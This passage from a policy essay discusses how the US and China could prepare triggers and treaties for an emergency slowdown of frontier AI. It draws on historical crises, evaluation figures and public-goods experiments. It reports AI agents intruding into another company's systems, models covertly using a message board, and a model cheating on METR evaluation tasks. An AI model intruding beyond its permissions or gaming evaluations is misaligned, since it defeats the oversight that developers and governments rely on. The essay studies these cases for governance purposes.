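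Longer-term reforms followed, including the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Under one reform, which resembles an automatic trigger, a bank whose score for global importance passes a threshold faces closer supervision and a higher capital requirement. Poorer countries had little influence over rules that affected them.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was much smaller. The malware encrypted files for ransom and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not arrived in time. Private companies and Britain's recently founded National Cyber Security Centre led the response, mostly sharing information informally. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name. Britain then reorganised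 how it handles such attacks. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

COVID-19 is their example of failure. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency in January 2020, but countries responded separately. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments disputed the disease's origin, experts became partisan figures, and states competed for vaccines.

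Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

- The harm was symmetric, so all the major economies wanted a solution.
- Suitable institutions already existed.
- People understood what was happening and could describe it in a shared language.
- A few bodies had enough recognised authority to act quickly.

Elsewhere, the paper describes the conditions as how leaders frame a crisis and whether the main actors' incentives align, rather than as shared understanding and symmetric harm. The ideas are close, but the difference matters for AI because two states can want the same response even though one of them has suffered much more.

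An AI emergency could easily fail most of these conditions. If agents from one country's laboratory damaged another country's power grid, the harm would be one-sided, the victim might not know who was responsible, and blame would come before cooperation. That looks more like COVID-19 than the financial crisis. This weakens the case for waiting, because rivals are most likely to unite after a disaster that hurts both of them badly for reasons both understand, and nobody can count on an AI emergency being like that.

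Three chosen cases cannot establish which conditions matter. The World Health Organization and its emergency rules existed long before COVID-19, so having an institution in place is not enough. The cases also include different kinds of success. Stabilising banks took days or weeks, while the capital rules took years, and an emergency slowdown needs to be as fast as the bank stabilisation.

All three cases begin with a crisis, so they provide no evidence about agreements that states reached without one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, before anyone had fought over Antarctica or put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Those treaties were easier to agree on than an AI slowdown would be, because they mostly banned things that neither side much wanted to do, but they are still evidence against the claim that rivals bind themselves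 only after a disaster.

Wilkinson and colleagues advise having drafts and institutions ready. They want public AI safety institutes to have a formal role in a crisis, and governments to have emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set beforehand. Officials could then demand data and restrict operations temporarily, subject to courts and public scrutiny. They call this second best to agreeing on proper rules in advance.

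### Three texts that existed beforehand

Three other cases are more useful on timing, because it is possible to date both the preparation and the decision.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had voluntary guidelines from 1984 on how states should help each other after a nuclear accident, and others from 1985 on what they should report and how. Government experts turned these into two draft conventions in under four weeks that summer, and the IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The convention on early notification entered into force a month later.

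This was very fast for a treaty among Cold War rivals. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed partly to the IAEA, which provided a place to negotiate, and partly to the scale of the shared threat. The guidelines must have helped too, although nobody can say how long the drafting would have taken without them. Agreement was also easier because promising to report an accident is a much smaller commitment for a government than halting an industry.

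The conventions left a lot out. A state must notify others of a release that could matter for their safety, but it is the first to judge whether a release qualifies. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Neither convention requires safer reactors, and a separate treaty on reactor safety came only in 1994. The notification convention's text has not changed since 1986, which lends some support to the worry that early drafts become permanent.

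It can also take years before governments are willing to adopt a draft. Hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in cooling, replaced chemicals that harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 several countries, including the United States, proposed amending the Montreal Protocol, the main ozone treaty, to phase them down. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work together on the phase-down. The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it entered into force in 2019.

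Wilkinson and colleagues use Kigali to show that a finished draft speeds up agreement once the politics change, and that informal talks alongside the official ones let countries explore ideas freely. Yet agreement still took seven years, even with a draft from the start. The draft had not settled when developing countries would have to begin cutting or who would pay for it, and the final deal gave different groups of countries different schedules. There was no sudden emergency, so the case shows little about acting in a crisis. It does show that rivals can work on a text for years without leaving the talks.

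The European Union's Temporary Protection Directive comes closest to what supporters of an advance agreement want. The European Commission proposed it in May 2000, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia displaced large numbers of people, and member states adopted it in July 2001. It lets people fleeing a sudden emergency live and work in the EU without first going through a full individual asylum procedure. Activation is discretionary. The Commission proposes it, and the member states' ministers decide by qualified majority, so no single government can veto it.

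The EU's Temporary Protection Directive went unused for twenty years. Governments did not activate it in 2015, when more than a million people reached Europe by sea, and in 2020 the Commission proposed repealing it. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Commission proposed activation on 2 March, and ministers formally adopted the decision on 4 March, eight days after the invasion. Agreeing on the directive's rules had taken fourteen months.

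Even then, the directive had no numerical definition of a mass influx and no binding formula for sharing people among countries. That week, ministers had to settle how far it would cover non-Ukrainians who had lived in Ukraine, and they left part of the answer to national law. There was also no settled plan for what would follow when the protection ended.

EU members share courts and institutions, and they are not rivals as the United States and China are. In March 2022 nearly all of them also wanted to help, so eight days is probably close to the fastest that a discretionary trigger can work. The contrast between 2015 and 2022 is the most useful part of the case, because the text was the same both times and only the willingness to use it had changed. A slowdown agreement could likewise go unused in an emergency it was written for.

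### What the events of 2026 produced

The July intrusion and the disclosures after it partly test the claim that crises bring governments together. Industry and its observers reacted strongly. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for preparations in case developers needed to slow down. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, describes a debate about whether such preparations made sense. Many people in that debate grew more alarmed when they learned that OpenAI's models had been using their message board for months before anyone noticed.

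On 12 September Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, the only one it could carry out alone. Other major developers backed the essay, but White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes policymakers' reactions as mixed.

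The American government's main response was the White House Accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with six technology companies. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

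Officials and companies met again on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which is roughly what happened in July. They could make another intrusion less likely, but none of them limits how fast a company may train its next model.

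The United States and China also made diplomatic progress about ten weeks after the intrusion. At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The intrusion does not explain all of this progress, since the two leaders had already met in May and had other reasons to talk. *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails.

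They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had spoken more generally of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

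Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on precautions for AI, according to *ABD Başkanı Trump* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Türkiye, which gave no details of the precautions. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, uses a stronger phrase, but no text has been published, so it is impossible to tell whether the phrase refers to anything beyond the military understanding. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, The Straits Times reports.

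Companies slowed some of their own work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI paused training twice between July and the end of September, and describes governments over the same period as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a need for better safeguards and said no incident had caused it. Smaller research runs continue during the delay. He also called for federal law, because he did not think voluntary measures could get every company to take part. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

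According to a Fudan University page on one pause proposal, separate pauses like these achieve much less than a joint pause by well-resourced laboratories in several countries, with effective verification.

By early December 2026, no government had publicly committed to slowing frontier development, either immediately or in a future emergency. People who favour waiting can fairly say that the July incident was too small to count. An American company's agents had broken into another company's systems, China had reported no harm, and hardly any of the conditions that helped in 2008 were present. The governments agreed on modest and mostly familiar things: a communication line, audits, and a principle about human control that diplomats had discussed for years. This fits the older cases, in which governments under pressure mostly used ideas and texts they already had.

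Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither had published a statement of what evidence would lead him to order a slowdown.

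## Choosing the triggers

A trigger would be a statement of that kind that both governments agree on before the emergency. It could be based on the compute used in a training run, what a model can do in tests, how much AI research AI systems do themselves, or incidents that have already happened. All four are proxies for danger, which nobody can measure directly.

| Trigger | Who holds the data | How early it warns | How someone could game it | How soon it goes out of date |
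|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers and the companies that run the data centres | Before training starts | Split a run, or shift work to stages the count leaves out | Within months, as algorithms improve |
| Measured capability | Developers and any outside testers they admit | After some training, often before release | Pick a test set-up that gives a low score | Within months, once models reach the top of the scale |
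| Share of AI research done by AI | Developers only | Possibly long before any harm | Redefine what counts as research | Gradually, as researchers' jobs change |
| Incidents | Victims, developers, sometimes police | After something has gone wrong | Conceal the incident or dispute who caused it | Slowly |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals and finds that most start from training compute. Inspectors can count it, and a large run takes enough hardware that they could know about it in advance. But the proposed limits range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, so even people who favor this measure disagree about where danger begins. They also disagree about whether to count the compute used after the main training to refine or run a model. If that compute isn't counted, developers can use more of it without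 reaching the limit.

Any compute limit also goes out of date as algorithms improve. One proposal in the review has states meet every year in Geneva to revise the limit, while Heim and Koessler, two researchers on compute policy, would revise it as often as every couple of months. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. A limit of 10^25 would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^24 after three years to catch equally capable models. Heim and Koessler see the threshold as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. That seems right for a slowdown trigger too, so a very large training run should lead to an inspection rather than a general halt.

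Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, but their results are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to a novice trying to make a weapon. Righetti would first identify evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon, and then design practical tests based on it. Such a trial could take months, so it would have to start well before the emergency.

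The share of research done by AI is the most relevant measure for one of the three emergencies described earlier, the rapid automation of AI research, but it is also the hardest to define. Suppose AI systems do a share *s* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast: twice as fast at 50 percent, five times at 80 percent and ten times at 90 percent. An error of five percentage points in measuring the share hardly matters at 30 percent, but at 90 percent the true speed-up could be anywhere from about seven to twenty times. Actual research would speed up less, because experiments also wait for compute, but the share would still be least informative at high levels, where precision matters most. A company could also lower the measured share by keeping a person nominally in charge of each project.

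Incidents are the hardest triggers to dispute, but they come last, and some emergencies might not produce any until it is too late. Even after an incident, the victim may not know who is responsible, as happened in July.

### What the 2026 figures would do to a numerical threshold

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. It is an attractive number for a treaty because ministers could understand it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July intrusion, METR (2026) obtained three quite different values. The model had tried to cheat on some tasks, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

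| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. If an agreement started a slowdown at a 50-hour horizon, the model would be well below the threshold under the first method and above it under the other two. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, the choice of scoring method would move the trigger date by a year and a half.

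If negotiators wrote METR's standard method into the agreement, a model that cheated would get a lower score, even though a slowdown is meant partly to guard against models that break rules to reach a goal. I would want cheating to count as a separate warning sign. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so the problem is not limited to one model.

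In the second example, the score depended on the test set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 percent in a second set-up, where the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the second set-up with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the first set-up with reasoning at maximum. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding with the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

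With a trigger at 80 percent, Astra would score above or below it depending on the software used to run it. An agreement could name one set-up for the test, but people would keep improving the software outside the test, and the official score would then understate what the model could do in use. If the agreement instead required the best set-up available, a model that was already public could reach the trigger overnight because somebody had written a better program for running it. The second rule is safer, but a slowdown could then begin without any developer having trained a new model.

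Scores can also rise faster than negotiators expect. The April 2026 revision of ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark gives 0.5 percent as the best score by a leading model at the release in March. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the comparable set-up. Negotiators who chose a trigger of 50 percent in April, a hundred times the best score so far, might have thought they had years. The trigger would have gone off in September, before a first annual review. And a test on which the best model scores 99.9 percent can't show whether its successor is more capable.

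ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous abilities, and nobody has proposed it as a trigger. But tests that do could behave the same way, since they also depend on scoring rules and surrounding software. An agreement that relies on such tests needs a way to replace one without reopening the treaty.

### How many alarms would be real

Even a fairly good trigger would give mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. As an illustration, suppose the chance of real danger in any year is 5 percent, and the trigger detects 80 percent of real dangers but also goes off in 10 percent of safe years. Over 100 years, it would on average catch four of five real dangers and give 9.5 false alarms in the 95 safe years. About 30 percent of its alarms (4 out of 13.5) would be real.

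Whether to pause at an alarm depends on what a pause costs and what it saves. Call the cost *C*, and let *B* be the loss it prevents when the danger is real. The pause is worthwhile if 0.30 × *B* is greater than *C*, so *B* has to be at least 3.4 times *C*. If a pause prevents only half of the damage, the damage itself has to be nearly seven times the cost. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

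| Yearly chance of real danger | Real dangers detected | Safe years with a false alarm | Alarms that are real | Smallest *B*, as a multiple of *C*, that justifies a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 3.4 |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 33% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% | 13.4 |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% | 1.5 |

Better detection reduces the number of missed emergencies but barely changes how likely an alarm is to indicate real danger. That likelihood depends much more on the rate of false alarms and on the underlying chance of danger, which governments disagree about. Two governments could therefore accept the same test, see the same result and still differ over whether to stop. The table leaves out the pressure to relax the standard, which Mengesha notes builds up after false alarms.

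Starting with a smaller step can make it worthwhile to respond to an alarm at a lower ratio of *B* to *C*. Suppose an alarm first leads to a short freeze on the largest training runs, at a tenth of the cost of a full pause, while inspectors look more closely. Suppose their inspection confirms 90 percent of real dangers and clears 80 percent of false alarms. The parties then move to a full pause after about 41 percent of alarms, and the danger is real in about 65 percent of those cases. Counting the cost of the first step, the staged response is worthwhile once *B* is 1.9 times *C*, compared with 3.4 times for an immediate pause.

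The inspection wrongly clears one real danger in ten, and if the stakes are high enough, that risk outweighs the savings from staging. With these numbers, an immediate full pause is better when *B* is more than about 17 times *C*. Someone who thinks the danger might kill most of humanity will put *B* far above that and want to stop at the first alarm, while someone who expects a bad but recoverable cyberattack will prefer the staged response. The calculation also assumes that the freeze keeps the danger from growing during the inspection, which it would not do if AI agents were already loose.

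Combining triggers could also help. Suppose there are four independent indicators, each of which detects danger 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of safe years. If any one of them is enough to raise the alarm, there will be a false alarm in 34 percent of safe years. Requiring two of the four reduces that to 5 percent, while detection is still 97 percent and about half of all alarms are real. Actual indicators would do worse, because they would often depend on data from the same company, making their errors related, and because some dangers would show up in only one of them. The July intrusion, for example, was not preceded by any unusual training run that outsiders could have seen. A two-of-four rule therefore makes sense for a full pause but not for an initial review.

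### Not knowing where the danger begins

The calculation so far takes one decision-maker's point of view. But rivals must each decide whether to hold back without knowing how close they are to disaster. Economists have studied this problem in experiments with small amounts of money at stake. The experiments were designed with climate change in mind, though participants in the best-known one were not told so.

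In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than a threshold of 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, everyone proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Ten groups knew both the threshold and the loss. For the others, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain.

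| What the students did not know | Average chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The location of the threshold | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when the students were unsure of the threshold that would trigger the disaster, but not when they were unsure only how bad it would be. Not knowing the threshold also made their pledges unreliable. At least three quarters of them gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 percent gave at least the amount pledged when they knew the threshold.

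Incentives explain this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the nine other students give 15 each, a student's own contribution decides whether everyone loses €15, so it is well worth making. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more expensive chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the return. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each student would like the others to buy it.

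Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. In their model it holds as long as the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, which here is 15/0.95, or about 16 chips. They compared five ranges, with ten groups of ten students in each:

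| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. In the third row, every group suffered it. The results in the first and last rows are identical to those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those groups and should not count as fully separate confirmations.

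Mengesha cites the 2014 paper for the claim that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. Only the part about location is right. The 2014 experiment held the loss fixed at €15, partly because the earlier experiment had found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because Washington and Beijing do not need to agree on whether a loss of control would do billions of dollars in damage or kill billions of people. It matters much more whether they think the danger starts with the next model or several generations later.

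The expected size of the loss still matters, even though uncertainty about its size does not. If each student had stood to lose €150 rather than €15, the formula would allow a range of 158 chips, and cooperation could survive even the widest uncertainty in the experiment. A few weeks' halt would do far less harm than an AI catastrophe, so governments that took the catastrophe seriously might cooperate without knowing where the threshold was. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* gives the underlying theory that when avoiding the threshold is valuable enough, countries keep to the treaty because they fear crossing it.

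Setting a threshold in a treaty does not create that fear. If two states agree to slow down at 10^26 FLOP, they know where the legal line is but not where the danger is. Crossing the line by a little probably has no natural consequence, so the states would have to impose one themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about climate and cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that did not join.

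Later experiments tested whether a warning can restore cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and groups facing a very wide range had 42 percent. Repeated play therefore reduced the effect of uncertainty. Telling some groups halfway through that the threshold lay within 30 percent of its expected value did not help them. A warning accurate to within 10 percent raised the chance to 61 percent, but with ten groups per condition the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the warned groups aimed for the middle of the range. An extra $2 from each player would have made them safe, but only a fifth of the groups paid it.

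An AI warning would more likely show that danger is closer than everyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested that case in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in groups of five. The expected threshold for group contributions rose from 100 tokens to 150 midway through the game. Players gave much more after the warning, but only 28 percent of groups reached 150 when the warning was moderately precise and 36 percent when it was very precise. Of the groups that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, 64 percent reached it, so even certainty did not ensure success when the required effort was large. Pledges made after the warning predicted what people gave, but those made at the beginning did not. This suggests that states should restate their commitments when the first alarm comes instead of relying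 on pledges made years earlier.

I would not apply any of these percentages to governments. The players were students or online volunteers with a few dozen euros, dollars or pounds at stake, they started out equal, and a disaster hurt them all equally. The United States and China are unequal, have other ways to punish and reward each other, and must each deal with companies at home. There are also only two of them, which makes it easier to watch each other, although the number of players does not appear in the formula for the dividing line. The students' task was easier in one respect, because they knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered most when players did not know the odds, as governments do not with AI. I would trust the direction of the results, particularly the difference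 between the two kinds of uncertainty, but not much more.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

The best-known automatic trigger in an international agreement is for oil shortages. After the 1973 embargo, a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed in 1974 how they would respond to another shortage. If the group lost oil supplies equal to at least 7 percent of its normal consumption, each member would cut demand and they would share the remaining oil according to a formula. The agency's secretariat would confirm the shortfall, and the measures would then take effect unless a special majority of members voted to stop them, an arrangement called a reverse veto.

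In the agency's first fifty years, members never activated the oil-sharing system. The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 more than doubled the price of oil, but the overall shortfall stayed below the 7 percent trigger. The trigger measured lost supply, while most of the harm came from higher prices as companies and governments bought in panic. An AI agreement with a trigger based on training compute could fail to activate in an emergency for the same reason.

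In 1984 the IEA's members added a more flexible procedure, under which they consult and can release emergency stocks at any level of shortfall, and this is the one they have used. In January 1991 they agreed on a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available if war broke out in the Gulf, and they activated it within about a day of the first air strikes. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005 they needed four days. The European Union took eight days to activate temporary protection in 2022, so a discretionary trigger can work faster than that. But the IEA's members had stocks ready, a permanent staff and regular exercises. They were also allies, and releasing oil in a shortage is much more popular at home than stopping an industry.

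The 7 percent rule may still have been useful. Members built up their stocks and procedures because of the 1974 agreement, and the flexible system relies on them. But members chose 7 percent with a repeat of 1973 in mind, and the next crisis was different.

China's stock-market circuit breakers failed in the opposite way, by triggering too easily. From 1 January 2016, a 5 percent move in the main index of large Chinese shares stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 percent in the early afternoon. Trading resumed after the break, and within minutes the index was down 7 percent. On 7 January, the index hit both limits less than half an hour after the market opened. The regulator suspended the system that night.

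Investors who saw the index approach the limit had a reason to sell at once, because they might soon be unable to. Their selling pushed the index closer to the limit, which traders call a magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, later showed in a theoretical model how a circuit breaker can make its own activation more likely. Bad economic news, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders also contributed to the selling in January 2016.

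The gap between the two triggers probably mattered a great deal. After the first break, a further fall of 2 percentage points was enough to close the market. American exchanges pause trading after a fall of 7 percent and again at 13 percent, and close for the day only at 20 percent. In March 2020, American stocks fell far enough to trigger the first pause on four days, but never the second.

### Whether developers would rush

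Developers would have the same incentive as states to finish a large run before a freeze, but training can't speed up the way selling can. If a developer that uses half its chips to serve customers moved them all to training, it would at best halve the remaining time, so a run with eight weeks to go would still take at least four. Building new data centres takes months. Rushing therefore helps only if the developer sees the trigger coming several weeks ahead.

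Some triggers give more warning than others. A compute limit is known from the start, so a developer can plan around it for a year. Test scores give some notice, especially to the company that runs the tests, while incidents mostly give none. A developer or state that has just finished a large training run could also try to lock in its lead by triggering the slowdown itself, for example by exaggerating an incident.

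Backdating the restrictions to cover models that developers finished in the two months before the alarm would remove most of the reward for a last-minute sprint. Developers might dislike this intensely, and with reason, since they would lose the use of work that was allowed when they did it. The loss seems bearable for a slowdown of a few weeks.

The experiments suggest that a sharp, known threshold helps rivals cooperate, but the circuit breakers suggest that it also encourages them to rush to act before it is reached. One way to keep the cooperation and limit the rush is to have a clear threshold automatically trigger a mild first step, such as a brief inspection, and to leave the stronger step to a decision that weighs several kinds of evidence. Rivals would gain little by racing to avoid a brief inspection, and they would find it harder to act ahead of a discretionary second step because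 it is harder to predict. But discretion also lets a government refuse, as European governments did in 2015, and a leading state would have the most reason to refuse. A reverse veto on the second step might be a reasonable compromise, although neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of accepting one.

### Shared warning signs and red lines

Several groups have proposed warning signs. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing agreed on a list of red lines. It said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers or regulators about any of these. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which had more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree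 on such limits by the end of 2026. By early December 2025, the United States and China had published no joint list.

The Beijing list is valuable mainly because scientists from both countries signed it, but it is not yet a set of triggers. Besides a prohibition, a trigger needs a definition of what evidence shows a violation and what happens next. For example, "improving itself without approval" might describe a model that rewrites its own training code, or one that suggests a change an engineer accepts after a glance. The measurement problems above apply to every item on the list.

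Other proposals are closer to working triggers. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model had them, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause similar work until suitable precautions were in place. This addresses the leader's fear of stopping alone, but it depends on the developer that finds the dangerous capabilities reporting them promptly, against its own interest. The scheme was also designed for companies, so rival governments would have to add a way to check compliance.

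Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with two stages. Training above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could then order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. This is close to the staged response in the error calculation, which uses compute as an easy first check and capability as the reason to stop. As written, the treaty covers models in development, so it would need an incident trigger to cover agents that are already running.

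Proposals also differ on who has to prove what. Righetti assumes that governments must show a model is dangerous before they intervene. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide evidence that it is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe, so the second rule, applied strictly today, would stop almost all frontier development. That makes it too sensitive as an emergency trigger. It is better suited to deciding whether a particular model may continue after a slowdown has begun.

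The United States and China could probably agree most easily on a shorter list than any of these. It could start with incidents, because a government can recognise an intrusion into its own networks without access to a rival's laboratory. One possible trigger is a developer's agents operating on other people's systems without permission for more than 24 hours. This would oblige the two governments to talk and the developer to stop the agents, but nothing more would follow automatically. The July intrusion would have met this condition on 12 July.

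## Legal and institutional forms

A trigger has no effect unless some instrument requires or authorizes a government to act on it. That instrument could be a treaty, a pair of matching national laws, a line in a summit statement or a contract between companies. More binding forms would settle more of the slowdown in advance, but they take longer to create, and governments are more likely to refuse them.

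### Binding treaties

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave very little to settle during an emergency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the draft describes an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consensus and at first includes only the United States and China. Under the Council, a technical body monitors chips and training. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above the lower of the treaty's compute limits, and the technical body can pause a run if its staff find something alarming.

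The Director-General, who heads that body, can change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days, after which the change needs the Council's approval. This power is the part most worth borrowing, because under a plain consensus rule either government can block a restriction by doing nothing. Here the restriction starts first and can last a month, which may be all an emergency slowdown needs, before the two governments must agree to continue it.

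The power might still fail because Council members can veto the technical body's decisions. If one government can do this alone, it could cancel the change on the first day.

The draft as a whole differs from an emergency slowdown because it would already have halted frontier training, leaving little to slow. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt it in one step. It suggests that the two countries first promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking their own chips and research. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel agreed in September resembles those secure lines, but neither government has publicly promised to announce its training runs.

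The two-stage treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 leaves more to be decided during the emergency. States would agree on the compute threshold and the audits beforehand, but the safety institutes would decide whether to call a pause only when the danger appeared. The audits would take place in normal times, so inspectors and companies would already know each other when something went wrong.

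The weak point is that the institutes' international network cannot order a developer to stop. Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to share research and testing methods, and China was not among them. The treaty would require the United States and China to give an international body the power to stop developers, which is much more than either has offered. A milder version would let the institutes recommend a pause and let each government decide whether to order it.

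A framework convention would be looser still, with states adopting general duties first and adding detailed protocols later. *Look to the Skies*, an essay on aviation as a model for AI governance, reports that Singapore proposed one at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The wait for a protocol varies widely. The Montreal Protocol came about two and a half years after the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol came five years after the 1992 climate convention and took more than seven more years to enter into force. Because protocols can take this long, a framework convention is a poor way to start a short slowdown, though it could bring many countries into a long one.

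The most likely way for any of these treaties to fail is that no country signs it. In September, Trump told the UN that his administration totally rejects "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

### Which legal steps states can finish early

A treaty usually becomes binding in stages. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules. China has joined it, and the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law without having joined.

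| Step | What it does | Whether states can complete it before an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Usually shows only an intention to join, and the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It binds at once if the text says so | Yes |
| Ratification | The state formally consents to be bound, normally after approval at home | Yes |
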